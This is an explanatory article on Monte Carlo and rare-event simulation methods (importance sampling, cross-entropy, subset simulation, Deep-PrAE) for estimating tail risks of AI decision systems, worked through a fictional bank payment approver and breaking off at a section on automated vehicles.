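# Monte Carlo and scenario-simulation methods for estimating tail risks of AI decision systems

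## What is a tail risk, and how does Monte Carlo simulation estimate it?

Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by drawing random inputs many times and recording the results. One run is a single random draw of all the inputs, together with the outcome it produces. Insurers use the method to work out how bad a hurricane season could be, and banks use it to decide how much capital to hold against fraud and error. Researchers and engineers also apply it to artificial intelligence, to estimate how often an automated vehicle would crash, how often a language model would give dangerous instructions, or how much damage criminals could do with the help of AI.

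An AI decision system is an AI model together with the tools, rules and people around it, which produce decisions or actions. For example, a system for checking payments includes the model that scores them for signs of fraud, the score above which a payment is stopped, the rule that sends large payments to a clerk, and the clerk. Each of these affects how often money goes to the wrong place.

A tail risk is the likelihood and severity of outcomes far worse than usual. The name comes from the graph of a probability distribution, whose thin far end looks like a tail. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define AI risk by the same two parts. They also warn that analysts who are short of time may underestimate catastrophic risks.

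### One in a million, millions of times

A failure probability of one in a million is usually negligible for a single decision, but AI decision systems rarely make just one. If each query fails with probability p and the system answers N queries a day, the expected number of failures a day is Np. If the queries also fail independently, the chance of a day without failures is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−Np) for small p. With p at one in a million and 3 million queries a day, the operator should expect three failures a day, and only about one day in twenty will pass without any.

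Real systems are much larger than that. ChatGPT was approaching 1 billion weekly users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). If a billion people each sent one query a week, the system would answer about 143 million queries a day, and a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 143 times a day. Most users presumably send more than one query a week. An operator of a system this size therefore has to care about failures so rare that a tester with a few thousand test cases has almost no chance of seeing them.

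### How to describe a tail

The exceedance probability is the probability that a loss is larger than a stated amount, P(X > x). The exceedance curve plots this probability against x and falls as x increases. The return period, in years, is the reciprocal of the annual exceedance probability. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an introduction for actuaries, gives the example of a category 5 hurricane with an annual probability of 0.3% and therefore a return period of 333 years. The chance is 0.3% every year, including the year after a storm, so two such storms can occur less than 333 years apart.

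Value at risk starts from a chosen probability and gives the corresponding loss. The 99% value at risk over one year is the smallest amount that the year's loss has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, such as the worst 1% of years. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international rulebook for banks, describes it as the average of all potential losses beyond the value at risk.

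Two systems can have the same value at risk but very different expected shortfalls. Suppose that system A loses $1 million in 5% of years and nothing otherwise. System B loses $1 million in 4.5% of years, $100 million in 0.5%, and nothing otherwise. The 99% value at risk is $1 million for both, because B loses more than that in only 0.5% of years. The expected shortfall for the worst 1% of years is $1 million for A and $50.5 million for B.

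Bank regulators learned the limits of value at risk from the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) says that value at risk ignored losses with a probability below 1%. Banks therefore had an incentive to hold positions that carried little risk in normal conditions but large tail risk. The revised rules for trading losses use expected shortfall. The same argument applies to any AI system whose failures are usually minor but occasionally disastrous. However, expected shortfall is harder to estimate than value at risk because it depends on the size of the largest losses.

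### A year of payments, step by step

An imaginary bank has an automated payment approver that makes 10 million decisions a year. On average, it makes two serious wrong releases a year, letting through payments it should have stopped. Most of these cost the bank tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The bank wants to know the chance of a loss many times larger.

This set-up follows how banks model other kinds of operational loss. Shevchenko (2009), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, describes the practice under the Basel II rules, in which a bank picks one distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for the size of each, then holds enough capital to cover the 99.9th percentile of the yearly total. Operational losses in banking have a long tail, which includes Société Générale's loss of €4.9 billion in 2008.

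An input distribution is the assumed set of probabilities for the values an input can take, and the example needs two. The number of wrong releases per year follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, the usual choice for a count of rare, independent events. It fits here because the approver makes a huge number of decisions, each with a one-in-five-million chance of going seriously wrong. The probability of exactly k wrong releases in a year is e^(−2) × 2^k / k!, which gives a 13.5% chance of none, 27% of one, 27% of two, and about 5% of five or more.

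The size of each loss follows a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The bank believes that 5% of losses fall below $10,000 and 5% above $1 million, and these two figures determine the whole distribution. The median loss is $100,000, midway between them on the logarithmic scale. Each figure is 1.645 standard deviations from the median on that scale, so the standard deviation σ of the logarithm is ln(100) / (2 × 1.645), or about 1.40. The mean loss is the median times e^(σ²/2), or about $266,000, which is well above the median because a few very large losses raise the average.

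Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, sets out the simulation itself, which is short:

1. Draw the number of losses for one year from the Poisson distribution.
2. Draw a size for each of those losses from the lognormal distribution.
3. Add them up and record the total (and, if wanted, the largest single loss).
4. Repeat for as many simulated years as needed.

To make a draw, the computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up the value at that percentile of the distribution. Suppose the first number is 0.43. The Poisson probability of at most one loss is 0.41, and that of at most two is 0.68, so this year has two losses. Two more random numbers, 0.71 and 0.12, give sizes of about $217,000 and $19,000, and the year's total is $236,000. In the next year the first number is 0.08, so there are no losses. In the third year it is 0.78, for three losses,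 and the numbers 0.55, 0.34 and 0.986 give $119,000, $56,000 and $2.17 million. That year costs the bank $2.34 million, nearly all of it from one payment.

After simulating, say, 100,000 years, the analyst sorts them from worst to best. The share of years with a result above a given amount is the estimated exceedance probability for that amount. An exceedance curve plots these probabilities for either the largest single loss in each year or the year's total loss. Homer and Li (2017) say in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* that people often confuse the two curves. A year with losses of 500 and 300 counts as 500 on the first curve and 800 on the second.

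For the largest loss, a formula is available to check the simulation. The 99.9th percentile of a single loss is e^(3.09 × 1.40) times the median, or about $7.6 million. One loss in a thousand is bigger than that. With two losses a year on average, the bank should expect 0.002 such losses a year, and these very large losses again follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one in a year is therefore 1 − e^(−0.002), or about 0.2%. Homer and Li give the general version, 1 − e^(−λ(1 − F(x))), where λ is the average number of losses a year and F(x) is the probability that one loss is no larger than x. It yields the rest of the curve:

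| Amount | Chance that one loss exceeds it | Chance that a year's largest loss exceeds it | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | 63% | 1.6 years |
| $1 million | 5% | 9.5% | 10.5 years |
| $2.6 million | 1% | 2.0% | 50 years |
| $7.6 million | 0.1% | 0.2% | 500 years |
| $10 million | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The yearly total has no such exact formula, but it can be approximated. When the size distribution has a heavy tail, a very large yearly total nearly always comes from a single very large loss, so the chance that the total exceeds x is close to λ(1 − F(x)) when x is very large. This approximation gives a 99.9% value at risk of about $10 million for the total. The true figure is a little higher, because a year with one huge loss usually has one or two ordinary losses as well. A one-in-a-thousand year therefore costs roughly twenty times as much as the average year,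 which costs $533,000. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the yearly total would put the 99.9% value at risk at only $3.6 million.

Monte Carlo is the slowest of the four numerical methods that Shevchenko compares for calculating the yearly total, but it is simple to program and can handle complications that the formulas can't. For example, the bank might recover part of some losses, switch the approver off after the second wrong release in a month, or find that one fraud ring causes several losses at once. Each of these adds a line or two of code to the simulation.

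All of these results assume that losses follow a lognormal distribution, but another distribution that fits the ordinary losses equally well can have a very different tail.

### Chance and ignorance

The differences between simulated years are chance variation, which remains even if you know the true probabilities. If the bank knew for certain that the approver averages two wrong releases a year, it still wouldn't know whether there would be none or five next year.

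In practice the bank doesn't know the average either. Suppose its only evidence is one year of records, in which it found two wrong releases. A standard 95% confidence interval for the yearly average then runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. At the low end, the yearly chance of a loss above $7.6 million is about 0.02%, and at the high end it is about 0.7%, thirty times as high. This is uncertainty of knowledge, meaning ignorance of the true probabilities. Longer records would reduce it, but simulating more years would not, because every simulated year uses the same assumed average. Shevchenko treats the inputs as known in his calculations, and he notes that not knowing them can have a significant effect for losses that are rare and large, where past data are scarce.

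An analyst can separate the two by running the simulation in two loops. The outer loop draws a possible value of the yearly average, and the inner loop simulates many years with that value to produce one exceedance curve, so the full run produces a family of curves. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale of risk analyses by the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in which such a family is the highest level. The level below it is a single curve that combines all the uncertainty, so a reader cannot tell an unlucky year from a wrong assumption. For the payment approver, a single curve might show a 0.3% chance that losses exceed $7.6 million in a year. A manager would probably react differently to a confident estimate of 0.3% than to a range of 0.02% to 0.7%.

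### How many runs?

The simulation took two wrong releases a year as an input, and somebody had to estimate that rate. The direct way is to run the approver on many payments and count the wrong releases.

Let p be the true probability that one decision is a serious wrong release, and let n be the number of test runs. Each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The plain Monte Carlo estimate of p is the average score, which is the number of failures divided by n. Each score has mean p, so the estimate is right on average. Each score also has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/n.

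For rare failures, the variance taken alone looks reassuringly small. What matters is the relative error, the standard error of the estimate divided by the quantity estimated:

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The product np is the expected number of failures, and the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the sample contains. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. For 95% confidence that the estimate is within 10% of the true value, 1.96 standard errors must fit inside that 10%, which requires about 384 failures, or 384/p runs.

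| Failure probability p | Runs for 10% relative error | Runs for 95% confidence of being within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 384,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 384 million |
| 1 in 5 million (the payment approver) | 500 million | 1.92 billion |

The bank processes 10 million payments a year, so the last row equals 50 years of payments for the weaker standard and 192 for the stronger one.

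The figure of 384/p relies on the bell-curve approximation, and more cautious derivations give larger figures. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough requirement of 480/p for the same accuracy, and also proves a bound that works out at about 1,100/p. *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction* (Bai, Lam and Engelke, 2022) uses a cruder inequality that leads to 2,000/p. All four figures grow in proportion to 1/p.

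Ahn and colleagues raise a further problem with the customary 95% confidence level. It leaves a 5% chance that the estimate is off by more than the stated margin, and that chance is far larger than the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe. A very cautious decision-maker would have to treat those cases as if disaster were certain. They suggest lowering the chance of a bad estimate to about the probability of the event. The required number of runs grows only logarithmically as that chance shrinks, so for a one-in-a-million event, their bound on the number of runs rises about fourfold.

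With too few runs, the estimate is erratic and often zero. Bai and colleagues show this for an event with a true probability p of about 1.05 in a million. They computed the plain estimate 1,000 times, using a million samples each time. More than 30% of the estimates were exactly zero, and the largest was 6 in a million. This share of zeros is close to what theory predicts, since the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which here is 35%.

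The same arithmetic applies to the simulated years. In 100,000 of them, the bank should find about 200 with a loss above $7.6 million, for a relative error of 7%. Shevchenko recommends at least 100,000 runs, as a rule, for a 99.9% level. A laptop can simulate that many years in moments, because each one takes only a few random numbers and an addition. Each test of the approver, however, requires running the actual system on a realistic payment, and someone then has to establish whether the decision was right. Running 384/p such tests is often impractical, so researchers have developed faster ways of sampling.

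### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Testers of a good system may see no failures. The plain estimate of the failure probability is then zero, and so is its calculated standard error, as if the estimate were certain. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the usual formula for confidence bounds does not work in this case, but a simple formula can replace it.

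If the failure probability is p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which such a result would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any larger p would produce n passes in a row less than 5% of the time, so n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

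Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations in series of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives a bound of 10%, compared with the exact bound of 9.5%. Drug regulators also require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which adds that this practice can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. People make this mistake when they read the bound as an estimate. A bound of 3/n is compatible with a true rate of 3/n, a thousandth of that, or zero.

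When a system makes many decisions, even a low upper bound on its failure rate often allows many failures. Suppose the bank tests its approver on a million payments and finds no serious wrong release. The upper bound is 3 in a million, which allows up to 30 serious wrong releases over 10 million decisions a year. The true average in the example is two a year, and an approver with that failure rate would pass the test 82% of the time. To lower the bound to one in five million, the bank would need 15 million test payments without a failure. For a system that answers 143 million queries a day, the bound from a million tests without a failure allows more than 400 failures a day.

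All of this holds only if the runs are independent and come from the conditions of real use. Both assumptions fail easily.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the bank builds its million test payments from 10,000 real ones by making a hundred slightly different versions of each. If the versions of one payment nearly always pass or fail together, the test is equivalent to roughly 10,000 independent runs, and the bound is 3 in 10,000 rather than 3 in a million.

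The conditions of use matter even more. Suppose that one real payment in a thousand is an attempted fraud, that the approver wrongly releases one attempted fraud in 5,000, and that it makes no other serious mistakes. Its overall rate of serious mistakes is then one in five million, as in the example. If the test set contains no attempted frauds, the approver will pass every test however large n is, and the bank will still lose two payments a year.

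An intelligent adversary violates both assumptions. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI model that detects phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. If the first hundred attempts fail, the attackers learn from them and change the next one. The attempts are then no longer independent, and p generally rises. An analyst who assumes independent attempts and a fixed p will underestimate the chance that one eventually gets through.

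### Two separate tasks

The payment example combines two tasks that AI researchers mostly carry out separately. The first is to estimate how often a system fails in a given way by sampling its behaviour, which gives the one-in-five-million figure. This is difficult because rare failures take enormous numbers of runs to measure, and the runs have to resemble real use. The second is to estimate how much harm follows by simulating the chain of events after a failure, which gives the exceedance curve in dollars. These simulations take little compute, but unreliable inputs make their results unreliable, a problem Touzet and colleagues describe as "garbage in, garbage out". A bank can use past losses to choose its distributions, but many of the harms that people fear from advanced AI have few or no past cases, so analysts have to rely on expert judgement.

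## How can failures too rare for ordinary sampling be estimated?

Plain sampling takes about 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million failure probability with a 10% relative error. Two families of faster methods date from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common and reweights the results to recover the true probability. Splitting copies the runs that come closer to failure and estimates the small probability as a product of larger ones. Both methods can cut the number of runs by a factor of thousands, but they can also give an estimate far below the true probability with a small stated error.

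### More frauds in the test set

For the bank's payment approver, reaching the same accuracy takes 500 million random test payments. Nearly all of them are wasted, because the approver makes serious mistakes only on attempted frauds, which make up one payment in a thousand.

Suppose the bank instead builds a test set in which half the payments are attempted frauds. The approver wrongly releases one attempted fraud in 5,000, so a million tests should produce about 100 wrong releases. Frauds are 500 times as common in this test set as in real use, so the bank counts each wrong release as 1/500 of a failure. The total is 0.2 failures in a million payments, or one in five million, which is the correct rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 500 million tests to produce the same number of wrong releases.

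The correction depends on what the bank knows about real payments. If frauds actually make up one payment in 500, the estimate will be half what it should be.

In general, let f(x) be the probability density of the inputs in real use, and let F be the set of inputs on which the system fails. The proposal distribution, with density g(x), is the one that the tester draws from. The failure probability p is the integral of f over F, and multiplying and dividing by g doesn't change it:

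p = ∫_F f(x) dx = ∫_F [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

The last expression is an average over draws from g, in which each failure counts as its weight, w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and every other draw counts as zero. To estimate p from n draws, the tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that can happen in real use. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) states this condition formally. A test set containing only frauds would violate it if the approver also wrongly released other payments, such as mistyped ones.

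### Four standard deviations

In a standard example, "failure" means that a standard normal variable Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 4. The true probability, which anyone can look up, is about 3.2 in 100,000, so plain sampling takes about 3.2 million draws to estimate it with a 10% relative error.

Now draw from a normal distribution centred at 4 instead, with the same standard deviation. Half the draws will exceed 4. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves:

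w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8−4x)

Suppose the first four draws are 4.8, 3.1, 4.2 and 5.5. The draw of 3.1 is not a failure and counts as zero. The others have weights of about 1.4, 15 and 0.08 in 100,000. Dividing their sum by four gives an estimate of 4.1 in 100,000. This is the right order of magnitude, but four draws are far too few to rely on.

The number of draws needed follows from the variance. Averaged over all draws, with non-failures counted as zero, the squared weight is e^16 × P(Z > 8), or about 5.5p². Subtracting the square of the mean, p², leaves a variance of about 4.5p² per draw. The relative error after n draws is therefore √(4.5/n), which reaches 10% at about 450 draws. The same calculation for other centres gives:

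| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws above 4 | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

With the proposal centred at 8, nearly every draw is a failure, but importance sampling is hardly better than plain sampling. Most of the true failure probability lies just above 4. Draws near 8 have weights of about 10^(−14) and add practically nothing, while an occasional draw near 4 has a weight close to 1 and dominates the estimate. A proposal that is too narrow is even worse. With a centre of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.7, the weights grow so fast in the far tail that the variance is infinite. Owen (2018) warns more generally in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

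Bai and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the one-in-a-million probability that the average of ten standard normal numbers reaches 1.5, which plain sampling often estimated as zero. Their well-chosen proposal moved the centre of each number's distribution from 0 to 1.5. With a million draws per estimate, importance sampling had a relative error of about 0.2%, compared with about 100% for plain sampling, which would need more than 180 billion draws to match it. When they raised the threshold to 2, the true probability fell to 1.3 in 10 billion. All 1,000 plain estimates were then zero, while the relative error of importance sampling was still only about 0.3%.

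Importance sampling is easy with normal inputs because their tails are thin and shifting the mean of the sampling distribution is enough. When the same researchers switched to heavy-tailed inputs, they could not easily apply importance sampling and used a different technique.

### How to choose the proposal

The best possible proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to its probability in real use. Its density is f(x)/p on the failure set and zero elsewhere. Every weight then equals p, so the variance is zero and a single draw gives the exact answer. But constructing this proposal requires p, the failure probability the tester is trying to find. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) describes it as useful mainly as a guide to the shape a good proposal should approximate.

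The cross-entropy method automates this. The tester picks a family of distributions that are easy to draw from, such as normal distributions with different centres, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler distance, which describes how much one distribution differs from another. For many common families, the closest member is the one whose mean equals the average input among real failures. When a failure is Z above 4, that average is 4.23.

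The tester can't compute this average without having seen some failures, so the method approaches the real threshold in stages. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give the procedure:

1. Draw a sample, say 1,000 inputs, from the current proposal, starting with the real distribution.
2. Find the level that the top 10% of the sample reach, and treat it as a temporary failure threshold. If it is beyond the real threshold, use the real one.
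3. Move the mean of the proposal to the weighted average of the draws that reach the threshold.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one. Then draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

Suppose a failure occurs when Z exceeds 4. Apart from sampling noise, the top 10% of the first sample lies above 1.28 and averages 1.75, so the next proposal is centred at 1.75. The top 10% of the second sample lies above 3.04, and its weighted average of 3.32 becomes the next centre. In the third round, more than 10% of the draws exceed 4, so the real threshold applies and the centre moves to 4.23. Finding the proposal takes 3,000 draws, and the estimate itself takes about 450 more.

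De Boer and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of five links of random length, estimating the probability that the shortest route from one end to the other is at least 2 units long. The method needed five rounds of 1,000 draws. It raised the mean length of one link from 0.25 to 1.69 but that of another only from 0.10 to 0.13, thereby identifying which links make the route long. A final sample of 100,000 draws gave an estimate of 1.34 in 100,000 with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million draws and about 2,000 times as much computing time to reach the same accuracy.

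### Splitting

Splitting requires no proposal distribution. It needs a score that measures how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars in a traffic simulation or the margin by which the payment approver stopped a fraud. The analyst sets a series of levels L1, L2, ..., Lm on this score, with the last at failure itself. A run can only fail by passing every level, so

p = P(S > L1) × P(S > L2 | S > L1) × ... × P(S > Lm | S > Lm−1)

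where S is the score and the vertical bar means "given that". Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, illustrates the idea with a fair coin. Getting m heads in a row is rare when m is large, but each further head has a probability of one half, and the product is 1/2^m.

In practice the levels are usually adaptive. The computer makes n ordinary runs, keeps the 10% with the highest scores, and sets the first level just below them, so the first factor in the product is 0.1. It then copies these survivors until there are n runs again, all above the first level, and repeats the process. When more than 10% of the runs are failures, it stops and uses the actual share of failures as the last factor. For Z above 4, the levels would be about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 31.7% of the runs above 3.72 also exceed 4, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317,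 or about 3.2 in 100,000.

Each copy has to differ from its parent, because an exact copy would add no information. If a run unfolds over time, the computer can duplicate it when it crosses a level and continue each copy with fresh random numbers. If all the inputs are fixed at the start, the computer makes a small random change to the survivor's inputs. It rejects the change if the new run is no longer above the level, and otherwise accepts it with a probability chosen to preserve the original distribution. Zuev uses a version of the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way to sample from distributions that are hard to draw from directly. Engineers usually call the adaptive method subset simulation, and probability theorists call it adaptive multilevel splitting.

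An idealised case with fixed levels and independent copies shows how many runs this method can save. Five levels with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure probability of one in 100,000. With n runs per level, the squared relative error of each level's estimated probability is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n), or 9/n. When independent estimates are multiplied, these squares approximately add up, giving 45/n for the product. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in total, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. For a failure probability of one in 10 billion, ten such levels take about 90,000 runs in total, compared with a trillion for plain sampling.

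Copies resemble the runs they were made from, so the estimate is less accurate than it would be if the copies were independent. If the random changes are tiny, a thousand copies of one survivor provide little more information than the survivor itself. If the changes are large, most changed runs fall back below the level and the computer rejects them.

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, ran subset simulation 500 times on a textbook problem and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, with a distribution closer to lognormal than to normal. He argues that the usual confidence interval, built from the mean and standard deviation, is not meaningful for such estimates, and that analysts should construct the interval on the logarithmic scale instead.

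### Missed failure regions

Suppose failure now means a value of Z above 4 or below −4, which doubles its probability to about 6.3 in 100,000. An analyst who considers only large positive values keeps the proposal centred at 4. After 450 draws, the estimate will be about 3.2 in 100,000, half the true probability, with a stated relative error of about 10% and no sign of the mistake in the output.

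The estimate is still mathematically unbiased. The proposal produces a value below −4 about once in 1.6 quadrillion draws, and each such value has a weight of at least 26 billion. Averaged over infinitely many experiments, these values would supply the missing half. They don't occur in experiments of practical size, and the standard error doesn't account for them because it is calculated only from the draws that did occur.

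The estimate can miss much more than half of the failure probability. If the other failure region started at −3, the true probability would be about 138 in 100,000, and the same proposal would still give 3.2 in 100,000. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. As failures become rarer, the true relative error of a proposal that covers only one side grows exponentially, but its estimates cluster tightly around that side's probability, and the relative error calculated from the sample stays small.

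An analyst who knows about both regions can easily fix this by drawing half the sample from a proposal centred at 4 and half from one centred at −4, and using the density of the mixture in the weights. This gives the correct answer with a 10% relative error after about 450 draws. Finding the regions is the hard part. The cross-entropy method won't necessarily help, because if its family contains only single bell curves of fixed width, no member of the family can cover both tails efficiently.

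Splitting can miss regions too, because a run that looks unpromising at an early level may be heading for the most likely failure. In one of Breitung's counterexamples, the system fails if an input u exceeds 4 or an input v exceeds 5. Both inputs are standard normal, so u accounts for 99% of the failure probability. At first, however, the score improves faster as v rises than as u does. Of the 1% of runs that score best, only about one in a hundred is there because of a high u. Breitung kept 50 of the 500 runs at each level, so the survivors at that stage will often include no such run. If the sampler loses them all and never reaches the high-u region again, it will estimate the failure probability at about 3 in 10 million, when it is really 3.2 in 100,000.

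*Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) reports 100 repetitions of subset simulation on a function of this type. The estimates formed two separate groups rather than one around the true value. An analyst who ran the method once could not tell which group the result belonged to.

Another of Breitung's examples has four equally likely failure regions. Only 9 of 50 repetitions found all four, and he warns that this may lead to underestimates. The symmetry probably limits the error here, since the share of runs that pass each level is the same in every region, so the product of these shares can be right even if some regions are lost. But real systems are unlikely to be so symmetrical. Breitung recommends using subset simulation only where another method can verify the result.

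Repeating the whole procedure from different random starting points is a partial check, since the runs may disagree. The analyst can also draw a share of the sample, say 10%, from the original distribution, which ensures that no weight exceeds 10. But that share is ordinary sampling, so it would still take many draws to find a rare region.

Plain sampling is slow but robust, and Zuev notes that engineers often use it to check other methods. It would take too long at the real threshold but is practical at a lower one. For example, 10,000 ordinary draws contain about 450 values of Z beyond 2 in either direction, and roughly half of them are negative, so the analyst would notice the second tail. The check assumes that near-failures lie in the same directions as failures, but Breitung's example with u and v shows that this can be false.

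### A guarantee against underestimates

Arief and colleagues designed Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), which estimates an upper bound on the failure probability, p. The method guarantees that this estimate will rarely fall below p by more than a chosen percentage. The number of draws needed for this guarantee grows with a power of the logarithm of 1/p, while plain sampling needs a number proportional to 1/p.

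The guarantee rests on a proof that importance sampling is efficient if the proposal is a mixture with one component for every dominating point. A dominating point is, roughly, the most likely failure in its part of the failure region, such as 4 or −4 in the two-tailed example. If the mixture leaves one out, the estimate can be far too low. When the system is a black box, which the tester can run but not analyse, nobody can list the dominating points in advance.

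Deep-PrAE replaces the true failure region with a larger one that it can analyse. It assumes that failures are monotone: if an input causes a failure, so does any input that is at least as extreme in every respect. Every input milder than a safe one is therefore also safe, so each safe test certifies a whole box of inputs. For example, a system that tolerates a 2-second delay combined with a 3-metre sensor error also tolerates any shorter delay combined with any smaller error.

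The method first collects a sample of safe and failing inputs with any sampler, even a poor one. It trains a neural network to separate the two groups, then adjusts the threshold until every input the network classifies as safe lies inside the certified boxes. The remaining region therefore contains every failure, along with some safe inputs. Because the network is built from piecewise linear functions, an optimisation program can find all the dominating points of this enlarged region. The method then uses importance sampling to estimate the region's probability, which is an upper bound on the probability of failure. If the network is poorly trained, the bound is looser but still valid.

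The researchers tested this on three problems with known or well-estimated answers:

- **Two failure regions in two dimensions.** The probability was as low as 4 × 10^(−24), and each method had 30,000 draws. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region and underestimated the probability by about 50%, with a stated relative error mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting was 30–40% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always contained the true value, and so did the cruder bounds that come from using the boxes without a neural network, although their upper bound was up to 100 times looser.
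- **Everything outside a five-dimensional ball.** Failures lie in every direction, so there are infinitely many dominating points. Cross-entropy proposals with 25, 50 and 75 components all gave estimates that were too low, again with small stated errors. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds, with between 49 and 153 components depending on the size of the network.
- **A random walk of ten steps that must cross a high level.** The upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability. Their relative error was below 5% after 30,000 draws, compared with 15% for plain sampling after a million.

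A fourth test, on a simulated car following another, had no known answer to compare with.

These results are good evidence that the underestimates are real and that standard methods don't flag them. They are weaker evidence of how widely the guarantee applies. The tester must know the distribution of the inputs, and that distribution must have light tails. The monotone condition is a bigger obstacle, because a tester can rarely confirm it for a black box. For the car simulation, the researchers plotted two-dimensional slices through a 15-dimensional input space and saw that the crashes looked monotone. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, an earlier version of the work, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that there is no guarantee without this condition. They suggest training a model to re-express the inputs so that the condition holds.

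The condition is plausible for braking, because a harder stop by the car in front is generally more dangerous. It is much less plausible for a neural network that classifies images or text. Bai, Huang and colleagues point out that a tiny change to an input can greatly change such a network's output, so the network may fail on one input but correctly handle both milder and more extreme inputs close to it.

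### Finding a failure is not the same as estimating its rate

Many safety tests look for failures without trying to measure how common they are. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm learns to steer a simulation toward failure, usually the most likely one it can find. In adversarial testing, people or programs try to construct inputs that make a system misbehave. Both methods can find a weakness in hours that random testing would take years to find. But because they seek out failures, the share of attempts that cause one is not an estimate of how often the system would fail in ordinary use.

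The cross-entropy method can either estimate the probability of a rare failure or search for one. De Boer and colleagues show that removing the weights turns it into a general search algorithm. In their demonstration, it finds a hidden string of ten zeros and ones in three rounds of 50 guesses. By then every guess is correct, although ten fair coin flips would match the string only once in 1,024 tries on average. The search can start from any distribution, so there is no real-world probability to recover with weights.

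In the example of Z above 4, 59% of draws from the final proposal, centred at 4.23, are failures. This is the failure rate under the proposal, so an analyst who ignores the weights would greatly overestimate the system's failure rate. Applying the weights to the same sample gives an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000.

The same problem arises when a team of testers breaks a chatbot's safeguards in 40 of 1,000 attempts. The 4% rate depends on the testers' skill and persistence, and it could be far above or below the rate among ordinary users. Converting the test rate to a real-world rate requires knowing how likely each input was in the test and how likely it is in real use. Human testers don't choose their inputs from a known distribution, so the weights for this conversion usually can't be calculated.

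A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The rule of three gives no upper bound on the failure probability in this case, because the search algorithm may have spent all its runs in the wrong part of the input space.

For some decisions, the failure rate hardly matters. If an attacker can find an input that reliably makes the payment approver release money, the attacker will use it repeatedly, however rare it was among past payments. The bank should fix the weakness as soon as a search finds it.

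When the failure rate matters, a search can provide a starting point for estimating it. Each failure found is a possible location for a component of the proposal distribution, and importance sampling can then estimate the probability of the failure region around it. Apart from sampling error, the sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on the total failure probability, because any region the search missed would add to the total.

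## How are rare crashes of automated vehicles estimated in simulation?

Scenario simulation of AI decision systems is most developed in driving. An automated vehicle makes decisions many times a second, its serious failures are rare, and researchers have detailed recordings of the traffic it must handle. They can run the driving software in simulated traffic to estimate how often it would crash.

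### Too many miles to drive

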